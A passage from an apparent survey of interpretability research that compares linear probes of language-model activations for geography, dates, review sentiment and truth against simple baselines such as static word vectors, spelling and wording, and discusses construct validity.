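In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) made that comparison with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector (here 300 numbers) based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the same places and historical figures, with the same split between training and test items.

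Among three standard embeddings, the R² for coordinates was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For the year of death, it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, respectively. These fixed vectors therefore account for about half of the variation, with no network processing the name. The published Llama-2 scores are higher, at 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year of death.

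To see what such a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names at each end of the map. For eastern places, these included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". For western places, they included American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and for southern places, "Mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words is a coordinate, but their similarity to place names correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

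The language models still did much better. Llama-2-7B beat GloVe by 0.28 to 0.41 in R² on the same test items. Averaging Llama-2's vectors for the pieces of a name, before any processing, gave an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings, so the advantage didn't come simply from combining those pieces.

### Right country, wrong town

To find out what the extra accuracy consisted of, Barenholtz then used an oracle, a predictor that receives part of the answer. The country oracle receives each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country. It puts every place in a country at the same point, yet its R² is 0.96, higher than that of any of the Llama-2 models. A similar oracle for centuries scores 1.00 after rounding. A predictor can therefore score highly on these lists without any information about where a place lies within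 its country.

To measure that finer information, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what was left. A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe reproduced the layout within countries, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it did no better than the oracle. The correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for the smaller Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe. All three were lower for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation did not exceed 0.12 for any representation.

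This is less damaging for dates than it sounds. The historical figures span nearly 2,800 years, and half of the Llama-2-7B predictions miss by more than 95 years, so the probe could hardly have ordered people within a century. Placing people in the right century is also much of a timeline's purpose.

The poor ordering of places within countries is partly due to how the probe is trained. A probe that minimises its total error mainly has to tell countries apart, because most of the variation is between countries. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that country membership could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its R² was almost zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2's activations evidently contain more local detail than the original probe used. Also removing everything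 that GloVe could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. This is probably the study's best evidence that the model has finer geographical information than simple word vectors do.

When whole continents were left out, every representation did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. A real map might fail this test too, because most of the Americas lie further west than nearly every place in the remaining training data, so the probe has to extrapolate. When whole periods of history were left out, the language models did slightly better than guessing the average (0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2), while the static vectors did worse.

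### One vector for each place

Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, since they can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are just as fixed as word vectors, but each belongs to one particular place or person. They covered 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares every method on those items alone:

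| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

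The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come within the margin of error of Llama-2-7B's on dates. Most of the language models' advantage over averaged words may therefore come from working out which place or person a name refers to. But on the map, the entity vectors' median error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. R² obscures this difference because it squares the errors, so it depends heavily on the few worst misses. Two probes can have the same R² even if one is usually much closer.

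The comparison also gives the entity vectors two advantages. They start with the correct identity of each place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and they were fitted to Wikipedia, the source of the lists of places. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations can be enough to produce most of the probe's accuracy once the place is identified.

### Floors, ceilings and the spelling of names

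A static embedding is one possible floor, but a researcher could choose other simple inputs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes stating the floor in advance and pairing it with a ceiling, the best score possible from everything the model receives. The difference between the two is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

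Selectivity also compares a probe with a control, but it changes the labels, whereas a floor changes the inputs.

The ceiling matters when a property is hard for any method to work out from the data. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, a task for which he could calculate the ceiling and the floor exactly. When he switched to noisier data, the network recovered about as much of the available information as before, even though a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of headroom was (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before the switch and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after it.

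For the Llama-2 probes, Garg computed a floor from spelling alone. He counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name and trained simple predictors on the counts, with no language model and no text apart from the names. For world places, the floor was 0.61. Nobody can calculate the ceiling here, because locating a city takes knowledge that isn't in its name, so he set it to 1. Llama-2-70B scored 0.911, which gives

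(0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.301 / 0.39 = 0.77

so the probe recovers about 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained. The other results vary widely:

| Names | Spelling floor | Share of headroom, Llama-2-7B | Share of headroom, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
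| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For places in New York City, predictions based only on the spelling of their names are better than the probe's on Llama-2-7B and about as good as the probe's on Llama-2-70B. Many of the names contain a borough or a number. The improvement with model size, which had suggested a developing map of the city, could equally come from better use of these clues.

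Spelling also did better on world places than any of the averaged word vectors, which scored 0.50 to 0.59 (on slightly fewer names, because some had no vector). One reason may be that about a quarter of the places came with a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but the rewritten names still include the state. The floor is the score of the best simple method tried so far, so a better method would raise it and lower the shares in the table. A ceiling below 1 would raise the positive shares. Garg therefore treats the shares as approximate. He also applied the method to true and false sentences and to the Othello board, which come up in later cases.

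The two floors test different things. The probe beats the spelling floor, which shows that Llama-2 supplies information about places that a reader couldn't learn from the names and training labels alone. That information could still be just the country each place is in.

### How word associations could produce a map

So far, word associations and a map have looked like competing explanations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a reason to think that the first can produce the second. They consider how often two words occur near each other compared with chance:

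P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. Suppose that for place names this ratio depends only on the distance between the places, with nearby cities mentioned together more often than distant ones. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points, the main directions of variation in a word embedding then follow waves across the map, and the slowest waves are the strongest. Slow waves give a rough position and faster ones refine it, so a linear probe can approximate a coordinate by adding up a few of them. Real places are not evenly spaced, but they found similar slow waves for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings and in a language model.

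When the researchers deleted the statistics for every pair of months from a Wikipedia embedding, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words are seasonal too. "Ski", for example, appears with December more often than with August. They expect the same to hold for geography, where many words besides city names are tied to a region.

If this is right, a static embedding already contains a blurred map. Its ability to match part of a language model's score is therefore not evidence that the language model lacks a map, but it undermines the use of a high R² as evidence that the model has learned more than word associations. Barenholtz makes only this second point and explicitly does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

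There is also evidence that the probe doesn't supply the whole layout. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) trained no probe in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They took the vectors that a commercial Google model outputs for a list of famous places, chose two pairs of places at opposite extremes, and used the differences between them as a direction. Projecting the other places onto it put about 81% of pairs in the right order by latitude and 90% by longitude (Kendall correlations of 0.615 and 0.795). Two pairs are too few to determine the order of all the other places, so the places must already be roughly in order in the vectors.

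It is still unclear what the order is based on. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest this may be because it has many replicas or because its name is made of ordinary words. In a similar experiment with news articles, the method could order days that fell between its examples but not days beyond them. They attribute this to changing topics in the news rather than a general axis for time.

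The known facts therefore support the claim that a weighted sum of Llama-2's activations gives an approximate location or date for the kinds of places and people covered by the training labels. These estimates are much more accurate than those based on the spelling of the name or the average of its word vectors. The facts do not show whether the direction stands for latitude or for a mixture of countries and regions, because both would give nearly the same values on these lists.

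### Does the model use its coordinates?

These baselines cannot explain what happens when researchers change the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They fixed it at different values while the model completed sentences such as "[title] by [artist] was written in 19", and this changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off a neuron that tracked location, the predictions that worsened most were largely about tropical climates, as one would expect whether the neuron represented latitude or climate.

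Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the coordinates in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They had it complete "[city] is located in the country of" and changed its activations to make a coordinate probe either more or less accurate. Pushing towards the true location raised the share of correct countries by only 0.18 percentage points, while pushing away from it cut the share almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already doing nearly as well as it could. Large changes may also damage an activation in ways that have little to do with geography, although random changes had no effect in a related test with a separate country classifier, which is some evidence against this. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that Chen and colleagues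 intervened only on the correspondence with real-world geography, so there is no other structure to compare it with.

The choice of question is a bigger problem. In the test with the classifier, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the predicted country. A map would produce this result, but so would a list of countries, because pushing south along a latitude direction made out of country features raises the scores of southern countries and lowers those of northern ones. A more informative test would be to move Marseille north within France and then ask the model whether it lies north of Lyon.

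Choosing better test facts could also help. When Barenholtz tested a reported "pain direction" from 25 language models, averaged word vectors also distinguished sentences about pain from ordinary controls (an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, against 0.91 to 1.00 for the models). The word vectors did much worse at distinguishing pain from intense but pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the directions from all 25 models separated the two. For places, he suggests using items whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. A text might describe an invented Villanueva on the coast of Norway, and a probe that relied on the name would put it in Spain or Latin America.

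## Restaurant reviews: equally accurate probes that measure different things

Restaurants with good waiters often have good cooks too, so reviews that praise the service tend to praise the food. A probe trained on such reviews to tell good service from bad might beat every floor and memorise nothing, and still give a score that depends partly on what the review says about the food.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls food sentiment a nuisance attribute in this case, meaning a property that differs from the target concept but may be correlated with it. A small example shows why accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad. One score is equal to T and the other to T + 0.5N:

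| Service | Food | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if only the food improves, the first score stays the same and the second rises by 0.5.

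### Changing the food and nothing else

To find out how much real probes resemble the second score, Klein needed pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, crowd workers had already written such pairs by changing what a review said about one aspect, such as the food. Klein added three more combinations of target and nuisance. In short biographies, the target was whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. A language model changed the gender by swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In Amazon product reviews, the target was a negative opinion, and the two nuisances were whether the review contains a negation such as "not" and whether the writer uses the first person. A typical edit turned "Would recommend" into "I would recommend".

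Such edits can easily change more than intended. Two judge models therefore compared the texts in each pair and were not told which one was edited. Klein kept a pair only if both rated the target as unchanged and nothing else important as changed. They accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the 210 food edits. On restaurant reviews that people had also labelled, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, up from 83% before filtering, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. As a further control, Klein made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms.

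Klein trained the probes on activations from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target and nuisance, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes, varying the layer and the fitting method. Klein also controlled how strongly T and N were correlated in the training data. In the most correlated version, N was 1 for 90% of the texts with T = 1 and 0 for 90% of those with T = 0. This is close to the natural rates in the biographies and somewhat above those in the restaurant reviews.

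The main measure compares the effect of an edit with the difference between the two classes:

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only N changes / average difference in score between T = 1 and T = 0

It is 0 for the score T in the example and 0.5 for T + 0.5N. A value of 1 would mean that rewriting what a review says about the food moves the "service" score as much as changing the service from bad to good.

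### Same accuracy, different mixtures

Klein picked out the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, within a margin of 0.01. After training on the most correlated data, their nuisance sensitivity varied widely:

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen / Gemma | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | Food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
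| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion | First person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative opinion | Negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Placebo edits typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. The restaurant figures are based on the least data, with 86 accepted food edits and only eight or nine equivalent probes per model. The biographies had more than 1,400 accepted edits and over 60 equivalent probes per model. In Qwen, the most sensitive of these biography probes responded to gender more than four times as strongly as the least sensitive one.

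Choosing the more accurate probe does not reliably avoid the problem. On restaurant reviews, more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance (rank correlations of −0.43 and −0.61 in the two models), but on biographies they were, if anything, more sensitive to it (0.11 and 0.38).

A probe can rely so heavily on food and still score an AUROC of 0.97 because food and service usually match in the correlated data. Only 10% of the reviews with good service describe bad food, and only 10% of those with bad service describe good food. If we draw one review from each class, food ranks the pair wrongly only when both reviews are exceptions, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A score that measured food alone would rank 81% of the pairs correctly and tie on 18%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

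Klein therefore also computed the AUROC on only the exceptions, where target and nuisance disagree. For Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best on restaurant reviews, this AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.69, around or slightly above chance. In the same test on online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance, the most accurate probes all scored below 0.5. More often than not, they ranked a harmless comment that mentioned one of these groups as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

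### Where the mixture comes from

When Klein trained the probes on data in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated, most of the effect disappeared. Sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon nuisances. For restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 in Qwen and between −0.10 and 0.08 in Gemma. The best AUROC for Qwen also fell, from 0.966 to 0.924, probably in part because food no longer helped predict service.

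The two Amazon nuisances, negation and the first person, help show whether probes pick up associations from language in general or from their own training sample. In ordinary reviews, negation does signal a negative opinion, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person appears in about two-thirds of each. When Klein made both nuisances correlate equally strongly with the target, the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation, so the training sample was enough to create the dependence.

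Restaurant reviews have a second source of mixing, which balanced data doesn't remove. Klein measured the cosine of the angle between the service and food directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found values of 0.65 to 0.83. A probe that follows the average difference between good and bad service therefore also partly follows the food direction. Individual reviews still shifted by about 0.25 in Qwen after a food edit, although the shifts went both ways and mostly cancelled out in the average.

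### What it costs to choose better

Researchers can't always collect balanced data, so Klein tested whether they could choose better probes from the correlated data. The usual rule takes the probe with the highest AUROC on a development set, which is separate from the test set. An alternative takes the one that does best on the development items where target and nuisance disagree. A third option also admits "erased" probes, for which Klein removed the average difference between N = 1 and N = 0 from the activations before training. The sensitivities, for Qwen and then Gemma, were:

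| Target and nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best on disagreeing items | Best on disagreeing items, erased probes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

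The second rule lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and the third by at most 0.007. Neither requires edited texts, but both require nuisance labels for the development items, and the erased probes require them for the training items too. The rules are worth using where those labels exist, but they only partly fix the problem, because the "service" score in Qwen still moves by a third of the gap between classes when only the food changes.

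The AUROC on disagreeing items also can't replace the other measures, because a score equal to −N, which measures only bad food, would rank those items perfectly.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a test score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct and asked what evidence would show that a test measures it. In their example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

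The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the view that the test measures anxiety. Near-zero correlations with social class, career aims and values count against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl describe a construct as a point in a network of laws that link it to observations and to other constructs, and a test is credible to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. A high correlation can even count against a test. For example, they would distrust an intelligence question that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren.

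Campbell and Fiske (1959) named the two kinds of evidence in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent evidence is agreement between a score and other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is no agreement, or suitably weak agreement, with measures of different constructs. Their classic example of a test that fails is a social intelligence test from George Washington University. Three of its parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a general mental alertness test, so there was little reason to think it measured anything separate.

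In these terms, agreement with known facts is mainly convergent evidence. Another of Klein's tests, in which edits changed the service but not the food, also provides convergent evidence. All the near-best probes passed it, with their outputs moving by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, yet their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. Facts can also provide discriminant evidence, but only if the researcher selects cases where the concept and its rival differ, such as a review that describes a charming waiter and cold soup.

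Held-out accuracy may not even be strong convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. Held-out items usually come from the same source as the training items, so a high score on them is closer to evidence of reliability.

Naming the problem has not solved it in psychology. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

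### When the wording becomes part of the measurement

Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Researchers often find a direction by writing two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and subtracting the average activations of the second set from those of the first. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines this method for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task the same.

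Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, but from different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, although they were all supposed to represent the same concept. The choice of wording could also change the answer to whether larger models separate tests from ordinary use better, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models appeared to separate them better with 21 of the pairs and worse with 15.

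The labelled items for scoring the directions were also flawed, because the test items were multiple-choice questions and the others were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words therefore separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël concludes that nobody should compare models using a single wording, and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

### Data that give less away

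Researchers can try to remove nuisances before training. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two versions of each, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one version was about aiming to reach a million followers this year, and the other was about needing the followers to see something. Because both versions follow the same template, length and sentence structure should be weak predictors of the label.

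Word choice still gave away the labels. With Llama-3-8B, a probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy from only the average of the word vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed the sentence. This need not be a flaw in the data, since people express ambition partly through words such as "aim". But success on these short texts is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. In longer stories, averaging over all the words no longer worked, while a probe on the activations of the latest word still followed the concept as it came and went. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtler patterns may still give away the labels.

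Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, went further and generated every sentence from a grammar, so they knew its voice, tense, sentiment and subject area and could set the correlations between them. Their probes passed a basic discriminant test, with high accuracy on their own concept and chance accuracy on the others. The probes got worse only once the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.5. Klein's results fit this fairly well. The 90% condition has a correlation of 0.8. In a milder condition with a correlation of 0.4, the near-best probes had sensitivities of at most 0.14 on the biographies and Amazon reviews, though they reached 0.19 on the online comments and 0.54 on the restaurant reviews.

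Mueller and colleagues also studied sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most features tracked a single concept, but when the researchers artificially increased the feature most correlated with a concept, other concepts often changed too. On average, the effect on the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the rest. A feature that appears to track one concept can therefore still affect others. The case on interventions returns to whether networks use the directions that researchers find.

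### Checking concepts against one another

Cronbach and Meehl's network suggests using known facts to check the relations between directions as well as each direction's labels. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) did this for image networks. In one dataset, every handwritten digit had its own colour, so the vector for "2" should lie closest to the vector for the colour of the 2s. Concept embedding models learn a vector for each labelled concept during training, and their vectors failed this test for 13% of the concepts.

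Directions from a linear probe passed that test but did poorly on photographs of birds, where the direction for "white breast" should resemble the one for "white belly". The probe predicted each concept accurately, but its groupings of concepts made little sense, and retraining it from a different random start changed which concepts were neighbours. A simple baseline that only recorded which labels occur together did much better.

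However, Raman and colleagues count concepts as related if they often occur together, so they reward a digit's vector for being close to its colour's. Klein would want a measure of the digit that ignores the colour. The closeness of service and food in restaurant reviews is therefore a success by Raman and colleagues' standard but a source of error by Klein's.

Relations that follow from meaning avoid this conflict, because a dog is a mammal in any dataset. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tested such pairs from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The vectors for the narrower and broader concepts had an average cosine of about 0.72, and the difference between them was almost perpendicular to the broader one. This is what we would expect if "dog" were "mammal" plus something independent. However, *A Geometric View for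 Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) mapped 1,628 human concepts onto the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that most of the human hierarchy was missing. For example, weekdays and months had their own features, but these fell outside the group for "time".

### Nuisances nobody has named

All of these checks require someone to specify in advance what the score should not depend on. Klein tested the restaurant probes against food, but a "service" probe that ignores food completely could still depend on the price, the length of the review or how cheerful the writer sounds. Ruling out these factors one at a time leaves fewer alternative interpretations, but it doesn't show how many remain, so Klein treats passing as necessary evidence of validity, not proof.

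The best candidates are often obvious only in hindsight, such as the word "not" for probes meant to detect true sentences.

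## Truth probes: thousands of true sentences and what they leave out

Language models often state falsehoods as fluently as facts. If a direction in a model's activations represented "true", people could use it to check a sentence instead of trusting the model's output. Known facts for testing such a direction are easy to collect, because a reference table can yield thousands of true sentences, and swapping entries between rows produces false ones.

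There is also reason to expect a network trained only to predict text to keep track of truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, imagine a model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth". The next sentence will probably call this an old misconception, whereas text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to the other planets. A network that distinguishes the two sentences can therefore predict the next words better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced this effect in a one-layer toy language model, using training data in which true and false statements tended to cluster separately. The network first memorised individual facts and then, much more slowly, came to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. Experiments on full-sized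 language models supported this account.

### True sentences without "not"

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in sentences with values from tables. The value in the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" comes from hydrogen's row, and the value in the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" comes from another row. For the sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote well-known scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and the researchers dropped 48 that at least one of them had questioned.

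Their probe was a small network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning which cities belong to which countries. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early Meta model, and 83% for Llama-2-7b. Llama-2's accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. When they asked OPT whether each sentence was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 54%.

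The probe was not just memorising its training sentences, because its accuracy on them fell from 86.4% to 62.5% when Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels. It was also not simply measuring how probable a sentence was as text. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62.

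However, hardly any of the sentences contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then gave it extra training, which included the affirmative version of every test sentence and negated sentences from the other topic. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

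| Test sentences | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would score 50%. Without the extra training, the probe scored below that in five cases out of six. A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the original right, and would score only about 18% on the negated facts, so this probe was not just ignoring the word. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had probably found another feature, which correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

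The examples Azaria and Mitchell discussed could not have revealed this. They included two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", and the probe correctly gave both a low score. But both are false, so a probe that treated negation as a sign of falsehood would also have scored them low.

### Cleaner sentences and new wordings

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets to expose this failure. They used simple, uncontroversial statements and one template for each dataset, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", so little varies within a dataset except the subject and truth of the statement. They also wrote versions with "not", comparisons of numbers using "larger than" and "smaller than", and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

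To decide where in the network to look, Marks and Tegmark ran Llama-2-13B on two prompts, one ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and the other with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Three places mattered: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point just before the answer. Activations at the name probably identify the city, and those just before the answer already encode the answer. They therefore took their readings from the end of the statement, usually at the full stop.

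Marks and Tegmark found the truth direction by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The standard way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. If another feature varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to truth, logistic regression tilts the boundary to reduce interference from that feature, which also tilts the probe's direction away from truth. In the larger models, the "mass-mean" direction that Marks and Tegmark used is about as accurate as the one from logistic regression.

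The datasets also test whether a direction represents how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. In the affirmative sentences, truth correlates positively with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the text, at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. In the negated sentences, the correlation is negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. A direction for probable text should therefore classify truth well in the affirmative sentences and worse than chance in the negated ones.

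Garg also computed floors for these datasets from words and short sequences of letters. Within a single dataset, most floors were near chance, between 0.45 and 0.65. For the number comparisons they were 0.99 and 0.97, because the answer can be predicted from the wording of the numbers. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than", for example, is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on number comparisons therefore reveals very little.

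Transfer from one dataset to another is a better test, since wording that helps with numbers doesn't help with Spanish. Garg trained each floor on the same sentences as the published mass-mean probe and compared their accuracy on new ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
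| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two transfers, the wording doesn't help distinguish true sentences from false ones, yet the probes are almost perfect. The transfer to negated translations is the more informative of the two, because a direction for probable text would have got most of those sentences wrong. Such a direction would also have scored well on the affirmative translations, where truth and text probability nearly coincide.

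In the other two transfers, the probes themselves fail. The wording floor for "smaller than" is 0.00 because a large first number, which indicated a true sentence in the training data, now always indicates a false one. The 13B probe is almost as wrong, and the 70B probe is close to chance. On negated cities, the floor is below chance because its classifier had memorised pairs of cities and countries, and adding "not" to the sentence reverses the label of every pair. The 70B probe does about as badly.

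The probe that transferred successfully to negated translations had been trained on negated sentences about cities. Those sentences contain no new geography, but training on them rules out any direction that works only when "not" is absent. Marks and Tegmark predicted that they would help for this reason.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that larger models have a more general representation of truth. In their plots, the two kinds of number comparison separate in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model. Accuracy on the number transfer rises from 0.07 to 0.55, which fits this suggestion, but accuracy on the city transfer falls from 0.75 to 0.37. One possible reason for the fall is where they took the readings, because they found that the largest model summarises a statement at its full stop less consistently.

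### A direction that ignores "not"

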